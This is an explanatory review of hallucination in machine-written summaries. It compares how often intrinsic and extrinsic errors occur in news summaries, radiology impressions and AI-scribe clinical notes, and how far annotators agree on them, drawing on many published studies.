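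- **How to count.** Each span contains one error. Two invented drugs in one sentence count as two errors, and an error that the summary repeats counts each time.
- **What medical knowledge to allow.** General advice is acceptable, but telling a patient who has had a seizure that they can continue driving, with no reason given, is an "incorrect fact" because it conflicts with medical knowledge.
- **What to do with removed details.** Hospital data has blanks in place of names, dates and other identifying details. Annotators treat a blank as missing information and do not guess what it contained. If a summary gives an unsupported dose for a drug whose name is blank, they mark the dose and leave the blank alone.

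The guidelines also show that the same sentence can be either kind of error, depending on the record. "Your pacemaker rate was increased to 50" contains an unsupported number if the record does not give that rate, and a contradicted fact if the record gives it as 40. Annotators therefore need to find the relevant line in the record before choosing a label. An annotator who misses it will label an intrinsic error, in the contradiction-based sense, as extrinsic.

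Cost limits how many people can check each summary. For their main model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, Seethakantha and colleagues had two clinicians label the errors without knowing which method had produced each summary, and then resolve their disagreements. They could afford only one clinician for two smaller models. One of these, Gemma 3, made 15 errors before the new training and 13 after, a difference so small that a second clinician could easily have changed it.

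### How far clinicians agree

Hegselmann and colleagues measured agreement before the two students discussed their labels. They used Krippendorff's alpha for the number of errors in each summary and F1 for the marked words. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but gives small differences less weight than large ones.

| What the students had to agree on | Doctor-written summaries | Machine-written summaries |
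|---|---|---|
| Number of errors (alpha) | 0.629 | 0.826 |
| Which words were wrong (F1) | 0.479 | 0.440 |
| Which words, and the type of error (F1) | 0.245 | 0.271 |

Two annotators can agree that a summary has three errors while marking different ones, so a high alpha is weak evidence that they found the same errors. After their discussion, the students agreed on an average of 1.14 errors per machine-written summary. Of these, both had independently found 0.67 and had given the same label to 0.43. One student withdrew about a third of his or her original marks on these summaries.

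The F1 scores in the last row are low partly because the students chose from eleven labels, nine of them for unsupported facts. If one student labels an invented symptom as an unsupported condition and the other labels it as an unsupported word, they disagree about the label but both treat the error as extrinsic. The students probably agreed more on whether an error was intrinsic or extrinsic than on its exact label.

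Bedi and colleagues had the same two clinicians annotate summaries from three medical datasets. The clinicians judged only whether the source supported each sentence, without separating intrinsic errors from extrinsic ones.

| | Consultation notes | Hospital stays | Radiology impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 465 | 228 | 79 |
| Marked unsupported by either clinician | 36 | 14 | 3 |
| Marked unsupported by both | 24 | 4 | 2 |
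| Same label | 97.4% | 95.6% | 98.7% |
| Kappa | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Summaries on which they agreed whether there was any error | 14 of 15 | 10 of 16 | 14 of 15 |

The radiology kappa depends on three sentences, and it would have dropped from 0.79 to 0.49 if the clinicians had agreed on one of them instead of two. The consultation notes are stronger evidence that clinicians can agree well on what a source supports.

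The poor agreement on hospital stays may be due to the length of the records, which averaged 115 sentences, compared with 52 for a consultation and 8 for a set of radiology findings. To confirm that a sentence is supported, a clinician may have to search the whole record, and one may find a passage that the other missed. The clinicians agreed much more closely on which important facts the hospital summaries left out, with a kappa of 0.82. For that task, they could look for each sentence of the record in a much shorter summary.

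Clinicians can also disagree about what counts as an error. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 20 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models had to order the events, interpret the laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. Seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise marked the errors using the types in Hegselmann and colleagues' guidelines, and rated the risk of each from 0 (none) to 5 (catastrophic). Unlike the German students, they could consult medical references such as PubMed.

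The annotators' agreement was 0.272 on the type of error and 0.347 on the level of risk. The measure resembles the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two people share by the number either used. The measure does not correct for chance, so these figures are not comparable with kappas. On the hospital summaries in the table above, a similar calculation gives 4 out of 14, or 0.29.

Kim and colleagues give three of the annotators' objections to one answer, a timeline that GPT-4o wrote for a patient with fatigue, weak legs and bleeding gums. One annotator noted that the timeline left out a gastric bypass from six years earlier, which was important for the diagnosis, and labelled this "other unsupported". An omission is neither an intrinsic nor an extrinsic error. Another wrote that the content was accurate but the timeline did not account for two earlier visits to the doctor, and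 chose "condition unsupported". A third objected that the timeline put findings from the clinic and the emergency department at the wrong points, and chose "time unsupported".

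## Which kind of error dominates in news summaries?

When researchers first counted the two kinds of error separately, in summaries of BBC articles, extrinsic errors were far more common. The split was closer to even in summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Large language models make fewer errors of both kinds. The strongest models may now make more intrinsic errors than extrinsic ones, but that conclusion is based on fewer than 200 hand-classified errors.

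### BBC articles before large language models

The four systems that Maynez and colleagues tested were small networks trained on XSum itself, so their results are now out of date. Two of the systems are Transformers, the design that large language models also use. For each set of 500 summaries, the table gives the percentage in which all three annotators found an error.

| Writer | Any error | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Both kinds | Unfaithful but true |
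|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 75.3 | 19.9 | 63.3 | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Convolutional network | 78.5 | 17.7 | 71.5 | 10.7 | 5.4 |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 79.3 | 19.1 | 68.1 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| BERTS2S, pretrained Transformer | 73.1 | 16.9 | 64.1 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| BBC journalist | 76.9 | 7.4 | 73.1 | 3.6 | not tested |

Even the best system overall, BERTS2S, produced summaries that contained extrinsic errors nearly four times as often as intrinsic ones. The journalists' own sentences, which were like those the systems had learned from, had more extrinsic content than any system's. Intrinsic errors, however, were at least twice as common in the systems' summaries as in the journalists', and the difference was statistically significant for all four systems. Some of the journalists' intrinsic "errors" were also harmless. For example, an article might mention Barack Obama and the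 office of the president without connecting them, and a journalist who wrote "President Obama" would have made a correct link that the text didn't support.

Most of what the systems added was also untrue. Maynez and colleagues report that over 90 per cent of BERTS2S's hallucinations were false, but their full results give 89 per cent: 73.1 per cent of its summaries contained hallucinations, and the annotators accepted 7.8 percentage points of these as true. Across the four systems, the annotators accepted about 6 per cent of the summaries with extrinsic errors and about 6 per cent of those with intrinsic errors, so extrinsic errors were no more likely to be true. The test was harsh, however, because all three annotators had to accept the whole summary.

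These labels sort errors by origin, while the researchers' entailment classifier gives a rough idea of how many summaries contradict the article. It rated 37.8 per cent of BERTS2S's summaries as neutral, meaning the article neither supported nor contradicted them, and 20.4 per cent as contradictory. For the pointer-generator, the figures were much closer, at 34.4 and 27.2 per cent. Neutral summaries were more common for both models, but I would not rely on these figures. The classifier also found contradictions in 20 per cent of the journalists' sentences, which is hard to believe because the journalists were introducing their own stories.

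A later pretrained system, PEGASUS, produced a similar mix. For *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, crowd workers checked 2,561 of its XSum summaries, usually with one worker per summary. They found at least one error in 71.1 per cent, extrinsic errors in 58.8 per cent, intrinsic errors in 22.0 per cent and both kinds in 9.63 per cent. Adding the two kinds counts the summaries with both twice, so the overlap has to come off once:

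$$58.8 + 22.0 - 9.63 = 71.17$$

This matches the reported total apart from rounding. About 49 per cent of the summaries had only extrinsic errors, and about 12 per cent had only intrinsic errors.

The intrinsic figure is less reliable than the extrinsic one. When extra workers labelled 100 of the summaries, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.56 on whether a summary had an extrinsic error but only 0.19 on whether it had an intrinsic one. The total also doesn't show that PEGASUS was hardly better than BERTS2S, because a PEGASUS summary was counted as having an error if one worker said so, while the 73.1 per cent for BERTS2S required three annotators to agree.

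Some of the details counted as errors in the PEGASUS summaries were true. One article reported the BBC's denial that it had faked a chase between an iguana and some snakes. The summary correctly placed the scene in *Planet Earth II*, but the worker deleted the title because the article did not name the programme.

### Why CNN and Daily Mail summaries have a different mix

Tang and colleagues pooled the human labels from four datasets and calculated what share of the errors was extrinsic. They counted the error types found in faulty summaries, so the shares do not measure how many summaries were faulty. On XSum, about 70 per cent of errors were extrinsic for older networks, early Transformers and later pretrained systems such as BART and PEGASUS alike. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the share was about 50 per cent and fell slightly as systems improved.

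They also counted summaries that contained a single type of error, for a test of automatic checkers. Most of these came from older systems.

| Type of error | CNN and Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic, noun phrase | 183 | 196 |
| Intrinsic, predicate | 60 | 113 |
| Intrinsic, whole sentence | – | 17 |
| Extrinsic, noun phrase | 220 | 434 |
| Extrinsic, predicate | 129 | 181 |
| Extrinsic, whole sentence | – | 197 |
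| **Extrinsic share** | **59%** | **71%** |

The gap is narrower in this sample, partly because older systems made more extrinsic errors on CNN and Daily Mail articles. Some of the remaining gap comes from 197 cases in which the annotators rejected an entire XSum summary as extrinsic. Without these whole-sentence errors, the XSum share falls to 67 per cent.

Much of the difference probably comes from copying. Systems trained on the more extractive CNN and Daily Mail highlights learn to copy from the article, and a system that copies most of its words adds little outside information. It can still make errors by joining passages that don't belong together. For example, if an article reports that one minister resigned and another defended the budget, a system that splices the two sentences can make the wrong minister resign without using any new words. That error is intrinsic, so a more extractive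 style almost automatically lowers the extrinsic share of errors.

The corrected PEGASUS summaries fit this explanation. About 70 per cent of their text overlapped with the article before the workers edited them, and about 79 per cent did afterwards. But deleting unsupported words raises the overlap by itself, so the increase shows that unsupported content and new wording occur together, not that one causes the other.

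Tang and colleagues also note that XSum summaries tend to contain more errors in total, so extrinsic errors would have been less frequent in CNN and Daily Mail summaries than the contrast between 50 and 70 per cent suggests.

### The arrival of large language models

The amount of unsupported text fell sharply with large language models, which can summarise an article from a written instruction without training on a dataset's reference summaries. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) put several human-labelled datasets into one format and measured the share of words that annotators had marked as unsupported. It was 46.6 per cent in summaries from the four older XSum systems (an average of 9.5 words out of 20.5) and 3.0 per cent in the news summaries of RAGTruth, a dataset of language-model output (3.6 words out of 124). Huang and Lane caution that annotation rules as well as models probably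 contribute to such differences.

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, had six models summarise 943 news articles. Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field marked each summary, and a third reviewed it if they differed considerably. The share of summaries with at least one error varied enormously between models:

| Model | Summaries with an error |
|---|---|
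| GPT-3.5 | 5.7% |
| GPT-4 | 7.8% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 22.5% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 31.3% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 46.0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 65.4% |

The rate was 30.9 per cent for CNN and Daily Mail articles and 27.6 per cent for more recent news. The models were thus no worse on stories they were less likely to have seen in training, although the recent articles were also shorter. Summaries had 0.29 marked passages on average for the shortest third of articles and 0.44 for the longest third.

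*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher rates, with a clear, unwelcome error in between 39 per cent (GPT-4o) and 74 per cent (Command-R) of summaries. The researchers deliberately chose passages whose summaries had divided automatic checkers, so these are not general error rates. They also kept a separate label for "benign" additions, which a reader would accept because they are common knowledge or follow logically. A benign addition was the worst fault the annotators found in 21 per cent of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

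### Do the better models make mostly intrinsic errors?

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, compared GPT-4's summaries with human-written reference summaries on five tasks, using 50 new items for each. Annotators looked for faulty sentences, which the researchers then divided into intrinsic and extrinsic. The counts below are calculated from the extrinsic shares, which the paper gives as percentages.

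| Task | GPT-4: faulty sentences | GPT-4: extrinsic | Human: faulty sentences | Human: extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single news article | 8 | 4 (50%) | 13 | 8 (62%) |
| Several news articles | 5 | 2 (40%) | 62 | 45 (73%) |
| English news into Chinese | 16 | 6 (38%) | 15 | 5 (33%) |
| Dialogue | 5 | 2 (40%) | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| Computer code | 9 | 3 (33%) | 46 | 41 (89%) |

Averaged over the tasks, 40 per cent of GPT-4's faulty sentences were extrinsic, compared with 62 per cent of the human writers'. The human writers made many more extrinsic errors than GPT-4 when summarising several news articles or computer code, and about as many errors as GPT-4 in the translation task. But GPT-4's figures for the two English news tasks are based on 13 sentences in all, so relabelling one would change the extrinsic share by almost eight percentage points.

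*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) found that intrinsic errors predominated more strongly. Fourteen models summarised 1,278 CNN and Daily Mail articles. GPT-3.5 then split each summary into separate facts and checked whether the article entailed each one. By this measure, the articles did not support 2 per cent of the facts in GPT-3.5's own summaries, 3 per cent in GPT-4's, 9 per cent in those of OLMo 7B (a small open model) and 70 per cent in those of Alpaca 7B, the worst of the fourteen.

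The researchers manually classified 100 unsupported statements from the ten best models. In 83, the model had mishandled information from the article, most often by getting an entity or a predicate wrong. The other 17 were extrinsic errors, which added information from outside the article, and 11 of those came from one model, OLMo 7B. When the researchers coded 50 of OLMo's errors separately, 46 per cent were extrinsic, and many of these added a date or another time detail.

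GPT-3.5's decisions matched the researchers' on 91 of 100 sampled facts, so its own mistakes could account for much of a 2 or 3 per cent error rate. The hand classification avoids part of this problem because the researchers discarded ambiguous cases. But they could not classify errors that GPT-3.5 had missed. If it misses plausible additions more often than contradictions, the true extrinsic share is higher than 17 per cent.

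By contrast, Niu and colleagues found extrinsic errors more common in RAGTruth. They separated "conflict" with the article from "baseless" information, which is roughly the contradiction-based definition. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) reports 11,840 characters of baseless text and 6,151 of conflicting text in the news summaries. About two-thirds of the faulty text was therefore extrinsic, compared with 17 per cent of the faulty statements in HALOGEN.

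Several differences between the studies could explain this, and no one has measured how much each contributes. Counting characters gives extra weight to long errors, because an invented clause may take 60 characters while a wrong digit takes one. The definitions also differ. If a summary recombines words from the article into a claim that the article leaves open, the error is intrinsic under HALOGEN's definition but baseless under RAGTruth's. RAGTruth also counts added information as baseless even when it is true.

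The mix of models may be the main reason the two studies differ. Mistral 7B and the smallest Llama 2 wrote 62 per cent of the faulty news summaries in RAGTruth, and the two GPT models wrote less than 8 per cent, so the overall totals are poor evidence about stronger models. HALOGEN's results for OLMo suggest that weaker models add more information that isn't in the source. That would reconcile the two studies, but testing it properly would require the same annotators to label both sets of summaries.

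### Models from 2026

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one of their datasets, DiverseSumm, each summary covers several news articles. Four automatic checkers, all running on GPT-5.4, split the summaries into claims and checked them against the articles alone. The average score, roughly the share of claims the articles supported, was 0.82 for the human-written summaries and between 0.74 and 0.76 for the models.

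The checkers judged about a quarter of the models' claims unsupported, compared with 18 per cent of the claims in human summaries. This gap is more informative than the difference from GPT-4's 3 per cent in HALOGEN, which is a poor measure of progress because the newer test uses several articles at once and different checkers. Crowd workers who rated faithfulness from 1 to 5 also preferred the human summaries, by about 0.3 points on a sample of 24 DiverseSumm items.

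The human advantage reversed on another dataset, in which writers explain research papers to the general public. Checked against the paper alone, the human summaries scored 0.69 and the model summaries 0.72 to 0.75. When the checkers could also consult the web, the human score rose to about its level on the other datasets. The writers apparently added true background that was not in the paper, whereas the models stayed closer to the text.

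Liu and colleagues did not divide the unsupported claims into intrinsic and extrinsic, but they asked each of the five models to write an abstract of their own paper and listed eight errors. Six reversed or replaced something in the paper. For instance, Claude wrote that agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, when the researchers had used Krippendorff's alpha. The other two added details the paper does not support, such as a range of scores for one checker. Eight errors from a single scientific paper cannot establish a rate for news, but the proportions are closer to HALOGEN's than to those of the old BBC summaries.

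## What goes wrong when radiology findings are condensed?

A news summary mainly shortens an article, but a radiology impression also tells the referring doctor what the findings probably mean. Annotators who marked every statement that the findings do not entail as an error would therefore mark some sound interpretations as errors.

### What an impression may add

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* describes the impression as a "conclusion or diagnosis". Under this guidance, radiologists should give a specific diagnosis when possible and, where appropriate, list alternative diagnoses and suggest further tests. They should also briefly note any known significant adverse event related to the examination.

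Suppose the findings include an opacity at the base of the right lung, and the impression is "pneumonia". The findings do not entail pneumonia, because a collapsed section of lung can look similar. The diagnosis is therefore strictly an extrinsic error, although it is what the referring doctor wanted to know.

A radiologist may base a diagnosis on good evidence that is not in the findings. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) notes that a clear clinical question and some context can help radiologists offer a few likely diagnoses instead of a textbook list. For example, fever and a cough noted on the request form make pneumonia much more likely. A summariser that receives only the findings may write "pneumonia" without that evidence.

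Recommendations fit the definitions even less well. "Repeat the CT scan in three months" is neither true nor false, so no findings can entail or contradict it, and a clinician can only judge whether the advice is reasonable.

Radiologists and hospitals also differ on what makes a good impression. *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation* describes impressions as subjective and variable. Its model's MRI impressions had a ROUGE-L of 51 out of 100 at one San Francisco medical centre but only 25 at another hospital in the city. Some of that drop may reflect differences in local wording rather than mistakes.

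### Seven types of error

In *FAMESUMM*, Zhang and colleagues sorted the errors in medical summaries into seven types, using a contradiction-based definition of intrinsic and extrinsic errors. They drew 100 items from each of three datasets: the MEDIQA radiology reports, health questions from the public, and Chinese online consultations. Fine-tuned Transformers and a pointer-generator produced the summaries, so the results predate current large language models.

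The table gives their examples, using their English translations where the originals are Chinese. For the extrinsic types, they printed the reference summary instead of the source.

| Type of error | Share of summaries | Source or reference | Faulty summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic: entity relationship | 5.25% | Test for mycoplasma antibodies, and treat with erythromycin if positive | Get checked for erythromycin |
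| Intrinsic: entity | 3.00% | Height 176 cm | Height 1717 cm |
| Intrinsic: negation | 3.50% | Doctors cannot detect pneumoconiosis (a dust disease of the lungs) in its latency period | They can detect it |
| Intrinsic: question | 0.75% | A patient asks whether poor control of a condition can cause cerebral palsy in the baby | It can cause cerebral palsy |
| Extrinsic: template | 18.00% | Signs of a small pleural effusion | "No evidence of acute cardiopulmonary process" |
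| Extrinsic: extraneous fact | 14.50% | No sign of tuberculosis on the X-ray | No active or latent tuberculosis |
| Extrinsic: low specificity | 2.00% | What can I give my 8-month-old for constant vomiting? | What are the treatments for vomiting? |

The intrinsic types add up to 12.5 per cent and the extrinsic types to 34.5 per cent, which gives the reported total of 47 per cent.

These percentages do not fit the 300 items the paper describes, since 5.25 per cent of 300, for example, is 15.75. With 400 summaries, every percentage gives a whole number, and the totals are 50 intrinsic errors and 138 extrinsic ones, or 188 in all. The most likely explanation is that two systems summarised each of the Chinese dialogues, because the researchers compared two kinds of network on that dataset. If so, dialogues account for half of the summaries and radiology reports for only a quarter.

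The 47 per cent figure is therefore not an error rate for radiology, and the paper does not break it down by dataset. The mix of error types may have differed between datasets, since all four intrinsic examples come from the Chinese dialogues, while the template and extraneous-fact examples come from radiology.

The low-specificity errors arguably do not belong in the table. A question about treatments for vomiting leaves out the child's age but adds nothing false, so it is closer to an omission. Li and colleagues print a summary of what appears to be the same question that describes the child as "18 month old", which is a clear intrinsic error because the source gives the age as eight months.

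In the tuberculosis example, the faulty summary differs from the radiologist's by a single word, but it makes a claim that the X-ray could not establish. Latent tuberculosis usually leaves no trace on a chest X-ray, so a clear X-ray supports "no radiographic evidence of tuberculosis" but cannot rule out a latent infection.

Extraneous facts also appeared in summaries by GPT-3, an early large language model that the researchers fine-tuned on ten health questions. One patient described an outbreak of red, raised sores and asked about treatment. GPT-3's summary included the phrase "a skin infection caused by staphylococcus bacteria", although the patient had not mentioned a cause. Doctors reviewed summaries of health questions and dialogues, but no radiology impressions, and found that GPT-3 made more extrinsic errors than the other systems.

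### How a stock phrase replaces a finding

Template errors were the most common type. In the example, the radiologist noted slight blunting of the right costophrenic angle, the sharp corner between the diaphragm and the ribs. Fluid rounds off this corner, so the blunting suggested a small effusion. The system instead wrote a sentence that radiologists use when they see nothing newly wrong with the heart or lungs. Zhang and colleagues note that this sentence is common in the training data.

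The paper does not trace how the system arrived at the sentence, but an error like this could arise as follows:

1. During training, the system sees many normal chest reports whose impressions use the same few sentences. Abnormal reports have far more varied impressions.
2. It then receives a report with one small abnormality among several normal observations. Most of the text looks like the text of a normal report.
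3. The system assigns a probability to each possible summary. Suppose that the stock sentence gets 30 per cent, and the other 70 per cent is divided equally among 20 ways of describing the effusion. Each of those then gets only 3.5 per cent.
4. A system that outputs the single most probable summary writes the stock sentence, even though 70 per cent of the probability was on an abnormal chest.

A summary that states the chest is normal when the findings report an effusion makes a false statement and omits a finding. The error is hard to spot without rereading the findings because the summary is fluent and would often be correct for other patients.

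Stock phrases can cause similar errors outside radiology. When one person asked how long they would be contagious after a positive COVID-19 test, a system built to summarize health questions returned "What are the treatments for covid-19?" Zhang and colleagues call this a misinterpretation rather than a template error, but "What are the treatments for" opens many of the summaries they print.

Whether template errors are extrinsic is debatable. Li and colleagues give an almost identical example, in which the findings describe an opacity behind the heart and at the base of the left lung, but the summary reads "No acute cardiopulmonary process". They label it a negation error, which is one of the intrinsic types in *FAMESUMM*.

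This choice could reverse the overall result. If all 72 template errors counted as intrinsic, the totals would change from 50 intrinsic and 138 extrinsic to 122 and 66, and the intrinsic share would rise from 27 to 65 per cent. The best figure is probably between the two, because a stock sentence may go beyond the findings without contradicting them. But the intrinsic label suits the example in *FAMESUMM* better, because a doctor who reads that there is no acute process will not expect an effusion.

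The example from Li and colleagues is less clear. The opacity had "a rounded contour and possible central lucency", meaning a darker area in the middle. This also fits a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach sits in the chest. If the opacity was a hernia, the summary would be incomplete rather than false, because such a hernia is usually long-standing and not an acute heart or lung problem. Annotators need to know some radiology to recognise this possibility.

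### Changed findings and invented causes

Some errors alter a finding rather than replace the whole impression with a stock phrase. In a paper mainly about correcting such errors automatically, Li and colleagues annotate several in a machine-written summary of a radiology report. The summary changed the status of a finding that should have remained "unchanged" and gave the wrong diagnosis in place of a haemothorax (blood in the space around the lung). The researchers label both errors intrinsic.

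The same summary imposed a causal link that the report did not make and added further details, which were labelled extrinsic. Shortening a text can easily introduce causal links. If a report lists a rib fracture and a haemothorax in separate sentences, condensing them to "haemothorax due to rib fracture" adds a cause that the report did not state.

### Wrong sides and wrong vessels in stroke reports

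A study of stroke treatment shows more clearly how often particular details go wrong. In a mechanical thrombectomy, a doctor passes a catheter into a blocked brain artery and removes the clot. Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, collected 2,000 German reports of this procedure from the Charité hospital in Berlin. They trained seven models on 1,900 reports and tested them on the other 100. A radiology resident compared the summaries from the four best models with the original findings and consulted a neuroradiologist about discrepancies.

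Between 23 and 25 per cent of each model's summaries contained a hallucination. The researchers counted 114 hallucinations in 400 summaries. The most common error was naming the wrong side of the body, which accounted for 51 of the hallucinations (44.74 per cent), or about one for every eight summaries. Naming the wrong vessel was second, at 30.70 per cent of hallucinations.

The researchers did not separate intrinsic errors from extrinsic ones, but some of their examples are easy to classify. One summary described a successful procedure as unsuccessful, which is an intrinsic error. Another named an artery and a vessel segment that were not in the findings, which is an extrinsic error unless the findings imply that the doctor treated only a different vessel. Most wrong-side errors were probably intrinsic, because a thrombectomy report would normally give the side treated. If so, intrinsic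 errors made up a larger share here than the 27 per cent in *FAMESUMM*.

The hallucination rate leaves out many other mistakes. Gemma 2 gave the number of passes, meaning attempts to remove the clot, in 56 of its summaries. The reviewers judged 33 of these numbers not completely correct, but the study's breakdown lists only two hallucinated pass counts for that model. Some reports did not state the number, so the models had to work it out from the description. The share of Gemma 2's summaries with any false statement is therefore higher than its 23 per cent hallucination rate.

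One patient had a bleed during the procedure that stopped on its own. All four models omitted the bleed and wrote that there had been no complication. This closely resembles a template error, if most of the training reports described procedures without complications. It also reverses information that the American College of Radiology asks radiologists to include. Each model included relevant additional information, such as complications, for only 25 to 38 per cent of the 53 reports that contained it.

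The researchers tested small models, with at most nine billion parameters, and compressed them to save memory. The results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026, but they are more relevant to hospitals that want to run a small model on their own computers.

### Comparisons with scans that the system never saw

Radiologists routinely compare a scan with the patient's earlier ones, and systems trained on their reports learn to write such comparisons too. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched the MIMIC-CXR reports for words such as "unchanged", "stable" and "previous", and found at least one in 76.3 per cent of them. The share with a real comparison is somewhat lower, because "change" also occurs in phrases like "degenerative changes".

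Some systems write a report from a chest X-ray, so their source is an image rather than a findings section. They receive the current X-ray but no earlier report. Yet one wrote that the heart "remains mildly enlarged", and another described its outline as "stable". A single X-ray can show that a heart is enlarged, but not whether it was enlarged last month. These comparisons are therefore extrinsic, even if they are true.

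A third system, CXR-RePaiR, retrieves existing reports or sentences that best match the image instead of writing new ones. When it returned a comparison with an earlier scan, the comparison may have accurately described a different patient.

Ramesh and colleagues give examples of these errors but no rate. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) found references to earlier scans in 43.0 per cent of the reports that its own image-based system generated. The researchers then deleted sentences with such references from the training reports and retrained the system. The invented references fell by 99.8 per cent, but a score for clinical accuracy also fell by 4.0 per cent. This is good evidence that the system had learned to produce these references from the training reports. *Advancements in Radiology Report Generation*, a 2025 review, still lists comparisons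 with non-existent reports among the errors of current models.

The 43 per cent does not apply to systems that summarise written findings. If the findings include an unchanged effusion, the impression can repeat this faithfully. But the MEDIQA training reports come from the same collection that Ramesh and colleagues searched, so a summariser trained on them could also learn to write "unchanged" when the findings contain no comparison. The image studies cannot show how often that happens.

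### Impressions by newer models

Recent evaluations are more encouraging, but in most of them clinicians rate whole impressions instead of marking individual errors. *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) used 200 CT reports of cancer patients. Each report had three impressions: the original radiologist's, one by a model fine-tuned on the institution's reports, and one by a general-purpose model, which TechTarget identifies as GPT-4.1. Ten clinicians rated the impressions without knowing who or what had written each one.

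The radiologists clearly preferred the impressions written by humans and by the fine-tuned model to the general model's. Those who had written the original reports slightly preferred their own impressions to the fine-tuned model's, but the difference could have been due to chance. Independent radiologists had no preference between the human impressions and the fine-tuned model's, and the oncologists had no significant preference among any of the impressions. Some of the researchers work for Rad AI, the company that sells the fine-tuned model, so an independent replication would be useful.

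The preprint of *Comparison of AI-Generated Radiology Impressions* reports uniformly low ratings for harm to patients and low agreement between raters on several measures of quality. Impressions with low harm ratings may still contain errors. In *RadMatch* (2026), radiologists considered 71 per cent of the hallucinations in a set of deliberately altered reports clinically insignificant.

*Exploring the Role of AI in Enhancing Nuclear Medicine Report Impressions* comes closer to measuring errors. Its reviewers judged 92 of 100 impressions by ChatGPT-4o correct and relevant to the findings, compared with 91 of 100 by trainee doctors. ChatGPT-4o included a word expressing how certain the conclusion was in 94 per cent of its impressions, compared with 81 per cent for the trainees. Such words affect faithfulness, because "pneumonia" is a stronger claim than "possible pneumonia". But the reviewers'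 overall score combines correctness with relevance, so ChatGPT-4o's other eight impressions may have been wrong, irrelevant or both.

These results are better than those from some earlier comparisons. According to TechTarget, a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology* found radiologists' impressions more factually consistent than GPT-4's. *Evaluation of GPT-4's Chest X-Ray Impression Generation* found no significant difference between a radiologist's ratings of human and GPT-4 impressions when GPT-4 worked from written findings. Readers correctly identified whether a human or a machine had written the impression in 61 per cent of those cases, compared with 87 per cent when GPT-4 worked from the image alone.

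The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a recent comparison of four image-based generative models for chest X-rays, whose hallucination rates ranged from 5 to 55 per cent. Those figures include mistakes in reading the image, a step that summarising written findings does not involve.

Fewer studies check machine-written impressions sentence by sentence. The small *CARE* sample contained very few unsupported sentences, which suggests that such sentences are much less common than the older *FAMESUMM* figures might imply.

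Additions may be rarer still when a model does not have to condense anything. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), a language model rearranged complete reports into standard templates. Residents found unsupported content in 5 of 513 X-ray reports (1.0 per cent) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5 per cent). Among the 100 reports with the lowest similarity scores, the main fault was missing text in 63, wrong or misplaced text in 29, and a hallucination in four.

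## What goes wrong when a consultation becomes a clinical note?

Radiologists write their findings in medical language, so a summariser mostly has to condense them. With a consultation, the summariser has to turn a conversation into a clinical note, the record that the doctor signs. Many notes follow the SOAP format: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (examination and test results), assessment (what the doctor thinks is wrong) and plan. Programs called AI scribes draft these notes from a recording.

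### Turning speech into a record

In a conversation, two speakers often supply one fact between them. If a doctor asks about allergies and the patient answers "nothing", a reader needs both remarks to know that the patient has no allergies. The summariser also has to work out who is talking and about whom. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) lists errors that doctors found in an AI scribe's drafts. One draft recorded an anxiety drug as the patient's when the spouse was taking it. Another attributed the doctor's comment about side effects to the patient.

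People also correct themselves. *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a white paper from Abridge, which sells an AI scribe, gives the example of a patient who names Prozac as their antidepressant and then remembers that it is Lexapro. A note that lists Prozac uses a word from the conversation but contradicts the patient's correction, so the error is intrinsic under both definitions.

Doctors usually replace everyday words with medical ones, so "breathless on the stairs" becomes "exertional dyspnoea". A test that checked where a note's content came from only by searching the transcript for the same words would flag much of an accurate note.

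A summariser can also turn a patient's medical history into an instruction. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a report from a heart clinic, describes a draft note that included the advice "continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about their past cancer. The same clinic's software transcribed the heart drug nebivolol as the Dutch for "patient reports no fun". If a note repeats a transcription error like this, it matches the transcript but misreports the conversation.

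Some findings never reach the transcript. A doctor may listen to a patient's lungs, hear nothing unusual and move on without comment. *Beyond human ears*, a review of the risks of AI scribes, notes that they work from sound alone and miss visible signs of distress. It also warns that scribes have documented examinations that never took place. An annotator with only a transcript cannot tell a silent examination from an invented one, because the transcript supports "lungs clear" in neither case.

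Adding a camera to an AI scribe reduces omissions but does not prevent false statements. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe on video of simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, and 36 of those were incorrect entries rather than omissions. In one, it recorded no known allergies for a patient who was allergic to prawns.

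### Errors in 450 notes

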